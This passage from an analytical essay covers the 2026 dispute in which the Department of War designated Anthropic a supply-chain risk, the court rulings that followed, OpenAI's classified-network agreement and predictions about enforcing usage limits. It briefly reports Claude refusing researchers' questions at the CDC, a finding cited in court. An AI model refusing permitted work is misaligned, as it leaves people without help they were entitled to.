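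Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. The department made the designation formal on 3 March. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and stopped other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. However, Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) said that the designation plainly covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts.

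A provider can ordinarily cut off a customer that breaks its terms. Here the customer penalised the provider for insisting on terms, and nobody had shown that the department had broken any. The department also had good alternatives. Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Losing Claude still had drawbacks, but the department evidently preferred them to accepting the two limits.

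#### What the courts decided

In August, the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. The judge accepted that the department may choose its suppliers, but found no real evidence that it considered Anthropic a saboteur. For example, the department had kept negotiating a contract with the company right after designating it a risk.

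In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this law as not requiring bad intent. The majority found the fear of a refusal reasonable because Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and because Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent.

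Both pieces of evidence can be disputed. According to the California order, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Amodei had written that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, which is hard to reconcile with the appeals court's finding about its terms.

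The appeals case also showed that the department couldn't see how the model would behave, just as Anthropic couldn't see how the department used it. The government had given up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, but the court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" at the hearing.

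In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

The two sides still describe the limits differently. According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Under Secretary Emil Michael said in a November television interview that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. This description is much broader than the two uses the company refused to allow in the negotiations.

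Seventeen former national security officials warned the court that the ruling could discourage other developers from setting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. That is plausible, but the department's next agreement shows that it would still accept some conditions.

### OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

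OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes limits on the same two uses and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI also asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic.

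| | Anthropic's Claude Gov terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Uses the policy allows | "All lawful purposes", with stated limits |
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibits lethal autonomous warfare | Prohibits independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | Prohibits mass surveillance | Prohibits intentional domestic surveillance |
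| What the provider can check | No direct view of use, or of the risk scores | Classifiers that OpenAI runs, and staff with security clearance |
| Where the model runs | Partners' platforms | Cloud only, not on devices in the field |

OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce, and its account supports this in one important respect. A provider that runs its own classifiers can notice and perhaps block a forbidden request, while Anthropic had to rely on the department's word. Keeping the model in the cloud should also make it harder to build into a weapon that must work offline.

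OpenAI's wording, however, is narrower than Anthropic's. The weapons clause applies only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. The published extract gives a date for the main directive on autonomous weapons, but it doesn't exclude later versions of the other rules.

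The surveillance clause, which the two sides strengthened on 2 March, bans "deliberate" tracking, including with data the government has bought. That addresses much of Amodei's concern about purchased records. But Anthropic had also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, and a ban on deliberate tracking may not cover that.

OpenAI says that its system lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the limits. The classifiers face the same difficulty as a monitor trying to tell whether the target of a penetration test has consented, since whether an analyst may combine two sets of location data can depend on a legal authority that doesn't appear in the request. Staff with clearance could ask the department, but outsiders can't check how often they do or what happens if it refuses to answer.

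If the department broke the agreement, OpenAI could terminate it, though the company doesn't expect that to happen. The department would still have other suppliers, and OpenAI has seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's technical controls may therefore protect its limits better than the threat to terminate the agreement.

It is unclear why the department accepted these conditions and rejected Anthropic's. It may have cared mainly about the words "all lawful purposes", which OpenAI accepted and Anthropic didn't. It may also have minded Anthropic's public criticism more than its terms, as the California court's findings suggest.

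### Where the exchange should hold

The theory and the disputes of 2026 lead to different predictions for different customers. Each prediction can be tested, although some tests need records that only providers or auditors could collect.

| Customer | Prediction | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A bank that needs the model for years and has no equal alternative | Holds, if false alarms are rare and the bank can correct them | Many such banks leave or withhold evidence after one mistaken suspension |
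| A company that can get a similar model on easier terms | Fails once the burden of monitoring exceeds the difference in value | Such companies stay with the stricter provider |
| A customer with a single project or a cheap anonymous account | Fails, unless the customer has something else to lose, such as a deposit | Random audits find no more diversion near the end of a project than at its start |
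| A penetration-testing firm | Holds only if someone independent can confirm its clients' consent | Clients confirm nearly all of a random sample of tests that the firm reviewed alone |
| A government with several suppliers | Holds only for limits that the provider can enforce itself or that courts will uphold | The government accepts a supplier's refusal under terms that neither the supplier nor a court could enforce |

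The second prediction may be the easiest to test soon. When Anthropic's temporary exception for zero data retention ends, each company that relies on it will have to accept monitoring of stored records, go back to an older Claude model or find another provider. Anthropic could publish how many choose each option, with separate counts for companies that had a comparable model available and those that didn't.
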